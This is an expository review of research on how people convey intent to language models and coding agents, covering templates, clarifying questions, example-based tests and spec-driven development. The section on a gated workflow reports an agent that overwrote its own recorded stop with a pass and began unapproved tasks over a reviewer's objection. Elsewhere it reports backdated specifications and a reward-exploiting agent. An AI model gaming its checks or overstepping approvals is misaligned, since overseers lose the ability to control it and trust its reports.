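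Neither the 5W3H studies nor the OOPrompt study includes a prose version with the same information. Ghosh's checklist prompts were ordinary paragraphs without labelled fields, and they still did well, which suggests that a request doesn't need a special layout. A template's layout probably helps the writer more than the model, because it prompts the writer for facts and makes each one easy to find and change later.

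### When a model fills in the fields

A model can fill in the eight fields to save the user effort. In Peng's second paper, machine-filled templates didn't score significantly differently from hand-filled ones in any of the three languages. Peng concludes that a single sentence can achieve about the same alignment with the user's intent as a template completed by an expert.

This can't be right in general, because the model had only the sentence. Given "Plan a vacation in Europe", it can enter $2,500 as the budget, but nothing in the sentence shows whether the couple has $900 or $9,000. If the finished plan costs $2,500, a judge that compares it with the template will rate it a perfect match, whatever the couple can actually spend. Peng acknowledges that the study had no independent record of what the user wanted. DeepSeek-V3 also filled in the templates, wrote a third of the outputs and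 judged all of them, so its scores may be biased towards its own style.

In the third paper, templates filled in by a different model scored higher than those filled in by hand (4.93 against 4.68). A guess based on one sentence is unlikely to describe someone's wishes better than a careful account written by hand, so the higher score more likely reflects how detailed or polished the outputs were.

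A machine-filled template can also add requests the user never made. GPT-4o's scores in Japanese fell from 4.95 with the single-sentence prompt to 4.60 with the expanded one, and the judge criticized the responses for lacking figures and visual elements that the expanded prompt had requested. A user who wanted only a short explanation might not have minded their absence.

The 50-person study is better evidence about accuracy, because the participants knew what they wanted. Sixteen left the machine-filled template unchanged, 25 changed one or two fields, and nine changed three or more. Peng emphasises that 82% changed no more than two fields, but 68% had to correct at least one. Some of those who changed nothing may have accepted a plausible entry without thinking about it.

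When a model fills in a template automatically, it can replace a blank field with a wrong value, which is harder to spot. A user who would notice an empty budget field may assume that a wrong budget was chosen deliberately. Showing the model's guess in a form is still better than hiding it in a finished itinerary, provided the user reads the form. Marking the entries that the model supplied would make the form easier to check. Specification documents drafted by coding agents have the same problem, with many more entries to check.

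### Whether models ask useful questions

A model can ask a clarifying question instead of guessing, but it first has to recognise that information is missing. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often identified a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answered directly when given only the question. Supplying background documents made them even less likely to ask. A likely reason, given in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), is that developers train models mainly to answer questions and much less to decide when clarification is necessary.

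Telling a model to ask clarifying questions isn't enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models with such instructions either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to bring out the missing fact. They trained a small model with two separate rewards, one based on how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer and the other on whether the query had needed a question. The trained model beat the strongest competing method on three tests, although that method used a larger model.

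*ClarEval* measures how well coding agents ask clarifying questions when instructed to. The researchers took 750 programming problems and made three ambiguous versions of each, by removing the goal, removing technical conditions or replacing a precise term with a vague one. In their first reply, the 11 agents identified between 54% and 66% of the missing conditions. Over a whole conversation with a scripted user, they clarified between 39% and 95%. Aider, an editing tool running GPT-5, identified 59% in its first reply but clarified only 40% in conversation, so noticing a gap and following it up seem to be partly separate skills.

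Vague terms such as "clean up" caused the most trouble, probably because they already sound like instructions, which makes the missing detail harder to notice than an omitted sort order.

*ClarEval* also reports that GPT-4o wrote correct code for 89% of the clarified tasks but only 9% of the ambiguous ones. This gap exaggerates how much asking clarifying questions helps in ordinary use, because human reviewers checked that each ambiguous task was unsolvable without assumptions, while many omissions in real prompts are harmless.

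### What answering costs

Agents also differed in how many turns they took to clarify a missing condition. GPT5-Coder averaged 1.5, often by asking several questions in one message. Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 2.4 because it tended to ask about one detail and identify the next only after getting an answer.

*ClarEval* treats combined questions as efficient, but *LHAW*, which tests agents on long tasks, counts compound questions as a fault and found that they were the most common one. Both views are defensible, because three related questions in a numbered list let the user answer everything in one reply, but a single sentence that asks about three things often gets an answer to only one. *LHAW* also found that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked too little in 31%.

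Asking more clarifying questions doesn't always improve the work. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines software tasks in which an agent questions a simulated user before it starts. Success often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose, partly because the extra answers added irrelevant material to the prompt. A model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8%, asking an average of 3.0 questions compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

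*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from an older idea, that a question is worth asking when the expected benefit of the answer exceeds the effort of giving it. Suppose a travel planner intends to suggest a road trip, 30% of users won't drive, and an unsuitable plan wastes 20 minutes. Skipping the question wastes an average of 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes, so a question that takes 15 seconds to answer is worthwhile. If only 1% of users won't drive, skipping it wastes an average of 12 seconds, and the planner should just make the plan. A question can also be worth asking because its answer leads to a better second question, which makes the calculation harder.

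The same reasoning supports the advice of Terry and colleagues to agree in advance on actions that can't be undone. A question about which branch to delete takes seconds to answer, while a wrong guess could destroy days of work.

The calculation assumes that the user can answer the questions. A simulated user looks up the missing fact, but none of the sweater buyers in the study by Saracay and colleagues could answer all ten questions outright. Most travellers can easily state their budget, but they may not know what pace they would like until they have compared a crowded itinerary with a relaxed one.

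## Examples and tests in place of descriptions

A traveller who can't say what pace they want can still reject a crowded itinerary. Examples and tests rely on this ability to judge particular cases. A person who wants a program can write down some inputs with the correct outputs, or say which of a model's proposed pairs are correct. Researchers call the first approach programming by example. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (2024) explains that the program usually has to reproduce every given output exactly.

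It is easy to check whether a program reproduces a set of examples exactly, but a match doesn't show that it is the program the user wanted. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) points out that infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples and give different results for other inputs.

### Three examples that fit two rules

Suppose the student working on total_bill had shown the model some finished totals instead of asking it to "shorten" them. The first three rows of this table fit two different rules.

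| Total before the last step | Output the student wants | Rounding | Cutting off extra digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.4401 | 15.44 | 15.44 | 15.44 |
| 8.123 | 8.12 | 8.12 | 8.12 |
| 3.5 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 2.999 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.99 |

A student who gave only the first three examples could get a program that matches all of them but cuts off digits. The fourth example rules that program out. Leaving it out is an omission error, like forgetting to mention rounding, but harder to notice because three correct examples look complete.

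This gap is fairly easy to find by chance. The rules disagree whenever the third decimal is 5 or more, so three random totals would miss the difference only about one time in eight. Other gaps are much harder to find. Cutting off digits and always rounding down give the same result for every purchase and differ only on refunds, where cutting off digits turns −2.991 into −2.99 and rounding down turns it into −3.00. A student who tests only purchases could try hundreds of examples without finding the difference.

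People have some skill at choosing examples. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) found that people teaching others balanced typical examples against varied ones, and shifted the balance when resources were limited. But in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (2023), participants who used examples to describe patterns of text found it mentally challenging to think of text that the pattern should exclude. They could convey their intent just as well without these negative examples when the software also drew inferences from their choice of positive ones. For instance, someone who wanted to allow text of any length would probably not have shown only short pieces.

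### Approving tests that a model proposes

Software can also look for the missing case itself. TiCoder, a research tool partly developed at Microsoft, asks a model for many candidate programs and many tests, then runs every test on every program. It first asks the user about the test that divides the programs most evenly. If p programs pass a test and q fail it, the test's score is:

min(p, q) / max(p, q)

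If one of three programs passes a test and two fail it, TiCoder gives the test a score of 1/2. A test that all three pass scores 0, because approving it eliminates no programs. The user says whether the test should pass, should fail or makes no sense for the task, and TiCoder discards the programs whose results contradict the answer.

For example, a request for a function that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore" doesn't specify whether there can be more than two sequences, so some programs written for it accept "aa_bb_cc" and others don't. TiCoder asks the user whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc", and the user only has to answer yes or no.

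In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tried this with 15 programmers, about half from industry and half from universities. Each programmer did three short tasks, using a different assistant for each. In every task, the programmer had to find the one correct function among five candidates. One assistant showed all five immediately. The other two first asked about two tests and removed the functions that conflicted with the answers.

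| | No tests | Approve or reject each test | Write the correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Average time (seconds) | 328 | 284 | 254 |

Approving or rejecting tests significantly improved accuracy, and both kinds of test significantly reduced mental load. The other kind of test also improved accuracy, but that improvement and the differences in time could be due to chance.

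Some of the gain came from having fewer functions to choose from. Programmers who judged the tests correctly had only three or four left, which raises the success rate of a random guess from 20% to between 25% and 33%, far too little to explain 84%. A bigger limitation is that the researchers picked tests they knew would catch a wrong function, and answered participants' questions about the task. Ordinary users can't be sure that their tests will catch a wrong function, and may be less sure what they want.

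Writing an output was also riskier than approving one. One task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. When the assistant proposed 0 as the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6], everyone correctly approved it. When participants had to supply the answer, half wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved a 3 if the assistant had proposed it. A single misjudged test removes every correct program, so users need a way to skip tests they're unsure about.

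With simulated users, most of the benefit came from the first question. GPT-4-32k's accuracy on a set of short Python problems rose from 67% to 82% after one test and to 84% after five. These users consulted the correct solution and never made mistakes, so the figures are upper limits. Putting all of the benchmark's own tests in the prompt gave 81%, but a model can read a test and still write a program that fails it. TiCoder also had 100 candidate programs to choose from, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair.

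### Questions and borderline cases

A language model can also ask users about specific cases when there is no program to test. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had 388 people convey their views on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Some wrote a description, and some in the article group labelled existing articles instead. The rest spent five minutes with GPT-4, which asked yes-or-no questions, asked open questions or made up borderline cases for them to judge. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

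In most comparisons, predictions based on these exchanges were better than those based on written descriptions. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three subjects, though the difference for stealing bread wasn't statistically significant. People generally found the exchanges no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less.

The email task suggests why cases help. Borderline cases were the only method that significantly improved predictions over having no information. Written descriptions made predictions slightly worse, which may be chance, but some people had also described rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". A made-up address can also raise a question few people would think of, such as whether a plus sign is allowed.

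People who wrote descriptions couldn't revise them after seeing the test cases, so the study may understate what a careful writer could do. It also found no sign that answering GPT-4's questions changed people's later judgements. This is mildly reassuring about the risk that a model steers people while helping them form a goal, although five minutes is a short time to influence anyone.

Later work mostly improves how questions are chosen. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model to ask more useful questions, but tested it on simulated users. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* calculates which input would best separate the programs that remain plausible. This raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points and reduced the number of examples needed by up to 10.5. In the table of totals, for example, one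 total of 2.999 settles a question that any number of totals like 8.123 would leave open.

### Approving a wrong check

A test covers one input, while an assertion covers many at once because it states something that a program's output must always satisfy, such as "The result contains no repeated items." People could in theory review a few assertions instead of hundreds of tests, but they are much worse at judging assertions than tests.

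In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) had 86 Python programmers each judge ten assertions about short functions. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and equally confident about both. In one example, a function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. A model wrote a plausible assertion that skipped pairs of equal numbers, so the assertion would reject a correct answer for a list that contained 2.0 twice.

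These figures mean that approval adds little information. Half of the assertions in the experiment were correct, and among those that programmers approved, the share would be:

0.74 / (0.74 + 0.51) ≈ 59%

If 90% of the proposed assertions were correct, only 93% of the approved ones would be. The reliability of an approved assertion therefore depends mostly on the model that wrote it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these assertions. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

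Explanations in ordinary language didn't help overall. Poor explanations led to worse judgements than accurate ones, and made programmers more confident than they were with no explanation. Few other studies include human review; *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) found it in only 11 of 83 studies of checks written by language models.

An assertion can also be true but too weak. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every item in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated check found the gap by altering correct outputs and testing whether the specification rejected the altered versions. The check still needs some outputs that a person knows to be correct.

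### Goals fitted to a few cases

Experts make similar mistakes even in a notation with no ambiguous words. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and learns to collect as much reward as possible. Its designer states the goal as a reward function, a formula that gives each situation a number. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) warn that designers make sure the formula works in the situations they think of, but the agent later encounters others where it may fail. They propose that the agent treat the formula as evidence about what the designer wants and act cautiously in unfamiliar situations.

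Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design a reward function in a one-hour session. The agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It became thirsty at random and could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The goal was for it to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants had to choose four numbers:

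| Situation | Reward that copies the goal | One participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 |

All the available learning algorithms could learn from the rewards in the middle column, but 97% of participants wrote something more elaborate. The participant whose rewards are in the last column had ranked the situations from worst to best. But an agent adds up its rewards over time, so this one could collect about 0.3 × 200 = 60 points by standing at the water and drinking, without ever eating. Leaving to find food would risk −1 for every step it spent hungry and thirsty. Most participants ranked situations this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

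When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submitted reward functions led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. The layout changed at random each time a participant trained an agent, and a third of the layouts used opposite corners. Someone who trained only the required three agents therefore had a (2/3)³, or about 30%, chance of never seeing opposite corners. But more than half of the participants failed on that layout, so many of them must have seen it and still not found the fault in their reward function.

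Booth and colleagues also report that participants fitted their reward functions to a particular learning algorithm. Of the 22 who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This seems less damning because the researchers had offered a bonus for good results with the algorithm each participant chose. People who tune a prompt to one model and later switch may still face a similar problem, though the study didn't test prompts.

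Testing only the cases that look difficult may miss such faults. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) tested a tool that proposes new situations to a simulated designer, and some of the most useful ones looked easy. In one, a self-driving car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

### Rerunning tests and covering more cases

A test means the same thing no matter who reads it or when. Once the student has written that 2.999 must become 3.00, anyone can rerun the test after each change to the prompt and see whether it passes. Lahiri notes that the tests users approve in TiCoder can be reused on later versions of the code. Saved tests give people the fixed cases that trial and error lacks, and stop their standards from shifting unnoticed between outputs. People may still need to change a test if they learn it was wrong.

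Covering more cases takes more of the user's time. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, criticise tests for covering only a sample of a program's behaviour. Their tool translates the finished code into structured English and asks the user about lines that may not match the request. Eight participants, half of them with little programming experience, found it less laborious than TiCoder and more helpful for spotting mistakes. But with GPT-5.4 and simulated users, it asked about 9 questions on average for each general programming task and 86 for each finance task, which is more than most people would patiently answer. Only 55% to 66% of the questions led to a change in the code.

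Exact tests also suit some goals better than others. Yuan and colleagues note that data science outputs are often statistical and hard to judge from single examples, and a retirement toast has no single correct version. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) found only limited evidence that examples help convey what is hard to describe. They measured how well one model could pass about 1,200 concepts to another. Adding examples did little for the hardest ones, such as "comic voice", even though people agreed reasonably well about 76% of the concepts that models struggled with. Someone building the television-chef bot may therefore have to keep judging its jokes by hand.

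## Specification documents for coding agents

A whole application needs more requirements, examples and tests than anyone wants to retype, and they are easily lost in a chat. A developer might decide in Monday's session that the TODO app must save its list when the window closes. A new session on Thursday starts without that decision, and a colleague who joins the project never sees it. In spec-driven development, developers write such decisions into a specification document, which a coding agent then implements. The document stays with the code, so later sessions and other people can use it.

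Software engineers have recommended specifying software before building it for about fifty years, but specifications took a long time to write and went out of date as the code changed. An agent can now draft one in minutes and work from ordinary language, so specifications take much less effort to write. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories. Nearly all the files date from 2025 or later.

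### From a specification to working code

The usual sequence has five steps. For the TODO app, they might look like this:

1. The developer explains what the app is for, answers the agent's questions and corrects its draft of the specification. The finished document lists the features, rules out sharing for now and includes the acceptance criterion that a task added today must still be there tomorrow.
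2. The agent writes a technical plan, such as a web page that stores the list in the browser.
3. The agent divides the plan into small tasks, such as building the form and saving the list.
4. The agent works through the tasks and writes the code.
5. The developer or the agent checks the result against the acceptance criteria, for example by adding a task, closing the window and opening it again.

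A developer who wanted a phone app could correct the plan at the second step, before any code exists.

Three of the most widely used tools are GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's code editor Kiro, and Fission AI's OpenSpec. Microsoft (2026), which owns GitHub, describes Spec Kit as a structured way to turn requirements into plans, tasks and validation steps. Agarwal and colleagues compared what the tools' documentation prescribes and measured the specifications people had published.

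| | Spec Kit | Kiro | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one specification covers | One requested change | One feature | One part of the system, with a separate document for each change |
| Where technical detail belongs | Plan | Design document | Design document |
| Human approval | User starts each step | Between phases | Not required |
| After the code is finished | Team decides whether to keep the document current | Team updates the feature's document | Tool merges the change into the main document and archives it |
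| Check against the code | On request | Optional tests based on the requirements | On request |
| Median length in words | 1,286 | 877 | 527 for main documents |

The tools also differ in how long they keep the specification in use. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) distinguishes three levels. Some teams use a specification for one task, some keep it to guide later changes, and some treat it as the real source of the program and never edit the code by hand. Every approach Böckeler found involved writing the specification first, but many were vague about what should happen to it afterwards.

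### What developers write down

Agarwal and colleagues studied how practice differs from these prescriptions. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built and released their own tool, and analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments. They also examined 36,890 specification files from 266 repositories, chosen to exclude homework and abandoned experiments. OpenSpec accounts for 78% of the files, and people who volunteer for an interview about specifications are probably keener on them than most developers.

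Most of the tool makers said that a specification should describe what to build, not how to build it, but most of the tool users included both. The documents in the repositories look more like what the users described. The researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge 1,000 of the documents, and estimated that 77.6% contain implementation detail. In 58.2%, the detail takes up a section or more. Three quarters of the documents with such detail name specifics such as classes, functions, files or library versions.

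Users added detail where they expected the agent to do badly, or where it couldn't have known something, such as the error codes of an internal system. Some of this detail may also be a requirement. A company that supports only one database needs the agent to use that database, whichever document the rule appears in. But a detailed specification can later become wrong, because developers often rename functions and replace libraries without changing what the program does.

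Most practitioners skipped specifications for small tasks, bug fixes and throwaway scripts, and an estimated 82% of the documents in the repositories describe new features. One participant pointed out that urgent repairs leave no time for the specification process, so a live system's behaviour can change without anyone updating its specification.

### What a good specification contains

A filled-in template can still leave out the important facts. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, tried to work out what separates good specifications from poor ones. They scored the documents of 114 open-source projects from 0 to 3 on each of ten qualities, seven of them taken from an international standard for software requirements. They then studied the best-scoring projects for each quality and extracted 40 practices, which they sorted into four groups:

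- Expressive: each requirement has one clear meaning and a way to check it. For example, one project required answers "within 5 seconds for networks up to 500 devices", where a vaguer document might have asked for fast answers.
- Precise: the documents list assumptions, dependencies, limits and unusual cases, such as what the program should do when an outside service fails.
- Interpretable: terms mean the same thing throughout, and every requirement has a number that the plan and tasks can refer to.
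- Compartmentalized: required behaviour stays separate from technical decisions, with links between the two.

A specification should visibly mark anything the writer hasn't decided, for example with "NEEDS CLARIFICATION", so that the agent doesn't quietly decide for them. This only works for gaps that the writer or the agent has noticed. One practitioner's team writes "must" instead of "should", which an agent might treat as optional.

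The researchers showed the practices to 15 practitioners, and a majority endorsed every one. But one participant expected agents to work out several of these matters themselves, and another doubted the value of tracing every requirement through to the code because "nobody will be interested in reading all the things that agents created". A document that follows all 40 practices could become so long that the model starts missing requirements, as happened with the crowded prompts in the trip-advisor experiments.

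Projects with higher-scoring specifications had a smaller share of commits (saved changes) that fixed bugs, with a median of 11.8% in the top third and 20.4% in the bottom third. Their code was also less complex, though an automated scanner found nearly as many bugs per thousand lines (0.235 against 0.248). The comparison doesn't adjust for team size, and the median number of contributors was 12.5 in the top third and 3 in the bottom third. Larger teams have more people to write documents and catch mistakes, which could explain both the better specifications and the better code. The scores also measure how clear and complete the text looks, so a specification can score well and still describe the wrong product.

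### Who writes specifications and who reads them

Nearly all the practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed had agents draft their specifications. They supplied the intent and reviewed the draft, and mostly wrote documents themselves only when the work was especially uncertain. Like a machine-filled template, an agent's draft can present a guess as the user's decision, so the review is very important.

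People often review specifications only in part. Of the 13 tool users, three read specifications in full, six read parts or skimmed them, and four left the review mainly to other agents. Four of the eight tool makers read everything. Those who read in full typically worked in organisations where several colleagues reviewed specifications together, so their thoroughness may reflect their workplace more than their diligence.

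Public GitHub records show little sign that anyone other than the author reads these specifications. Of the specification files with a recorded history, 98.3% have a single author, although 81.5% have only one recorded commit and so could hardly have had two. Among files with more than one commit, only about one in eleven has more than one author. Bots wrote 68.5% of the comments attached to particular lines of specifications, and 210 of the 266 repositories had no such comments. Colleagues may have discussed the documents in meetings or chats, which would leave no trace on GitHub.

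*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) argues that reviewing the specification should replace reviewing every line of generated code. This makes sense if the code can be regenerated at any time, but it assumes that somebody reads the specification carefully. When one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three, and the tests will pass despite the error.

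Reading only part of the document can be reasonable. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that people should focus on the problem statement, the main decisions and the acceptance criteria, since the rest is mostly background for the agent. Their interviews give this some support. Two of the 11 participants who set or checked the acceptance criteria themselves, or defined or reviewed the tests, complained that verification was hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. This doesn't prove that the first group caught more mistakes, as they may simply have worried less.

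Students under pressure left even more to the agent. In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) followed 18 pairs of software students who had one week to build an application with coding agents. The students had to write a dated specification for each part before its code. Agents committed 69% of the 277 specifications, sometimes after a request as short as "you can write the spec". Another 30% had no declared origin, and the students declared only three as handwritten. Only a third of the students who answered a survey felt the specification was truly theirs.

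The agents' specifications had a median length of 677 words, against 197 for those with no declared origin, and 91% listed acceptance criteria, compared with 73%. In one project, by contrast, 13 of the 17 specifications contained only a title and a sentence saying that details would follow. Another team asked its agent to create specifications backdated to the start of the project and rewrote the project's history to match. The assignment required 100,000 lines of code, which encouraged such shortcuts, so the results are a poor guide to professional teams. They do show that a complete set of documents is weak evidence that anyone thought about the requirements first.

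### Rules that the agent enforces on itself

Some teams try to make the process stricter by adding approval steps and reviewing agents. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) examined the logs of nine projects they had done this way with Claude Code. Some were programs, and others were books or research documents, including the paper itself. The user had to approve each document before the next stage. A reviewing agent checked each document for a fixed list of defects. Another agent carried out the tasks and could change only the files each task listed. After each block of tasks, the main agent had to check for undeclared changes and stop if it found any.

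On first review, the reviewing agent reported a defect serious enough to block progress in 15 of 20 documents, including all four specifications. The two most common kinds were technical claims without evidence and acceptance criteria that depended on opinion. A criterion such as "the list must be easy to use" would be in the second group, because two people could test the same app and disagree. Nobody checked whether the reported defects were real, and an agent given a list of defects to look for may be prone to reporting them.

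The main agent was more lenient with itself. It flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped because of them only four times. Most of the flagged changes came from file-syncing software or the authors' own requests, so continuing was often harmless. Once, however, the agent recorded a stop and seconds later ran a script to change it to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop remained in the log.

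Instructions that people give at an approval step can be as ambiguous as any prompt. In one incident, the main agent asked the authors whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones, and they replied by asking it to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent took this as permission to replace the figures and added four tasks to a list that the authors had already approved. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved the new tasks. The main agent edited them and started work within two minutes, and the authors later had to order it to put the original figures back.

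Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, were its only users and had Claude Code analyse the logs. They also didn't compare it with work done without the controls, so the study can't show how many mistakes the approval steps prevented.

### When the code and the specification disagree

Microsoft's *Engineering the frontier firm* describes specifications as living documents that stay synchronised with the code and tests. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, 14 of the 21 practitioners reported that their specifications had fallen out of sync.

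A specification and its code can stop matching in two ways. Suppose a specification requires a website to end a user's session after 30 minutes. If the agent writes code that ends it after 60, the code is wrong, which the researchers call implementation drift. If the agent gets it right but the team later changes the code to 60 minutes and forgets to update the document, the document is wrong, which they call spec decay. In both cases the document says 30 and the code says 60, so comparing them reveals the mismatch but not which number to change, and somebody has to remember what the team wanted. An agent that later works from the decayed document could also mistakenly change the limit back to 30.

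The two problems call for different responses. Practitioners who saw implementation drift blamed the model or their own instructions, and wrote down conventions they had left implicit. Those who saw spec decay limited the number of specifications or linked related ones, because a small change can affect features described in many other documents. The tools mostly help with implementation drift. OpenSpec, for instance, has a command for comparing the code with a requested change. The researchers couldn't establish whether any tool keeps checking after the work is finished, and people who wanted ongoing checks built their own. One participant found that a checking command worked about half the time.

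Practitioners also disagreed about whether to maintain specifications. Some updated one document as the system changed, some added a new document for every change and kept the old ones, and a few threw the specification away once the code worked. Throwing it away prevents it from becoming outdated but loses the record of the requirements. Keeping the old documents preserves that record, but an agent searching the project may find requirements that no longer apply.

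In OpenSpec projects, 47% of the main documents, which are supposed to stay current, have only one commit. Some of these may still be accurate, because the behaviour they describe may never have changed. A project's documents can also contradict one another. *From Prompt to Process* (2026), a comparison of six frameworks, lists this as the main risk of Spec Kit, where a developer might correct the specification but leave the old rule in the plan.

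### Benefits that are hard to separate from better models

Supporters expect specifications to improve quality, make results more predictable and speed up delivery. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) argues that an agent without one has to guess from a vague prompt what the developer wants. Most practitioners in the interviews agreed that specifications made agents more reliable. Tool users described less debugging and said agents completed larger or longer tasks with less supervision, while tool makers valued not having to explain the project again in every session.

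The participants could not tell how much of this came from the specifications, because they had adopted them while the models were also improving quickly. One participant thought the better models were largely responsible. Another preferred direct prompting to detailed plans.

The least favourable account is a Reddit post by a team that had used specifications for months. The team reported that working with them typically used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long, and concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." This is one anonymous post, and the team's failure to prove an improvement doesn't show that there was none. But the team had compared the two methods, which few others had done.

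Several practitioners said the extra planning saved them rework later. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the task. Spending an extra $2 and half an hour on planning, for example, would make sense for a payment system but not for renaming a button. The developer who writes the document may also not be the one who benefits, since it may be a colleague who understands the system better a year later. In a few organisations, developers and other staff exchanged specifications, and one product owner said these finally made it possible to see what the developers were doing, but people who worked alone saw no such benefit.

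### Whether the writing or the document helps

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come more from the developer having to state the goal before handing over the work than from the agent having the document. One participant said that writing a specification clarified the objective even for its author, and others discovered from the agent's draft what they had not yet decided. If so, any method that makes people plan first should help about as much, including the planning modes already built into coding agents.

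The researchers propose a three-way experiment to test the idea. Developers would do the same tasks under three conditions, with several versions of the models. The two explanations predict different results:

| Condition | If only the writing helps | If only the document helps |
|---|---|---|
| Write a specification and give it to the agent | Better than no specification | Better than no specification |
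| Write a specification but withhold it from the agent | Equally good | No better than no specification |
| Write no specification | Baseline | Baseline |

If both help, the second condition should fall somewhere between the other two.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment, and it would be hard to do well. Developers whose specification is withheld still have to write a prompt, and they could copy most of the specification into it from memory. Everyone would also need the same tasks, but people given a task by a researcher have less to work out than people pursuing their own goal. Finally, the experiment would need to control who writes the specification, because a developer who only skims an agent's draft may have articulated very little.

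### Comparisons without a developer

Researchers have run several controlled comparisons, but most tested agents working from prepared material. Those comparisons can show whether a document helps an agent, but not whether people benefit from writing one.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) found that coding agents benefited from being given a correct formal specification, but not from being told to write their own. A specification is formal if software can prove whether code satisfies it. Agents resolved 85.0% of real software issues without one, and telling them to write one first and verify their code against it brought no improvement. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, the rate rose to between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the formal language. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to change, but agents given the correct specification still scored an average of 6.9 percentage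 points higher than agents given only that information.

This counts against the strongest version of the articulation hypothesis, because the document helped even though no developer articulated anything while using it. But it also casts doubt on specifications that an agent writes from a one-line request, unless a person reads the draft and adds the missing facts.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) measured how much each part of a Spec Kit-style document contributes. The experiment used five programming tasks, a dozen versions of each description and 2,700 runs of the model Kimi K3. Cutting the full specification to a short user story raised the cost of a run by 29.7% but did not measurably change how often the agent succeeded. However, the agent solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, so a better description could hardly have raised the success rate.

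Removing a single section usually made little difference. Without the functional requirements, the edge cases or the success criteria, the cost fell slightly. Without the acceptance scenarios, which describe concrete situations and their expected results, the agent took 7.0% more turns. The general success criteria covered the same behaviour in more abstract terms, and removing them had no measurable effect. At the lowest reasoning setting, an unedited error report from a failing test was the cheapest description for four of the five tasks. This works for bugs that have a failing test, but someone who wants a new app has no such report.

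Smékal's 29.7% figure counts only the agent's work on a finished specification, so it is compatible with the Reddit team's much higher token use. If a run costs $1.30 with the short story and $1.00 with the full document, the saving disappears once drafting and planning cost 30 cents.

*Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026) reports a modest improvement in test writing when an agent works from specifications. That agent detected 41.1% of bugs in a single attempt and 63.2% over five attempts, compared with 36.9% and 53.4% for an ordinary agent. *Spec Kit Agents* (2026) compares two versions of a Spec Kit process but doesn't compare either with direct prompting. Adding steps that checked the documents against the existing code raised the success rate on 300 software issues from 56.5% to 58.2%, about five more issues, and made the runs take longer.
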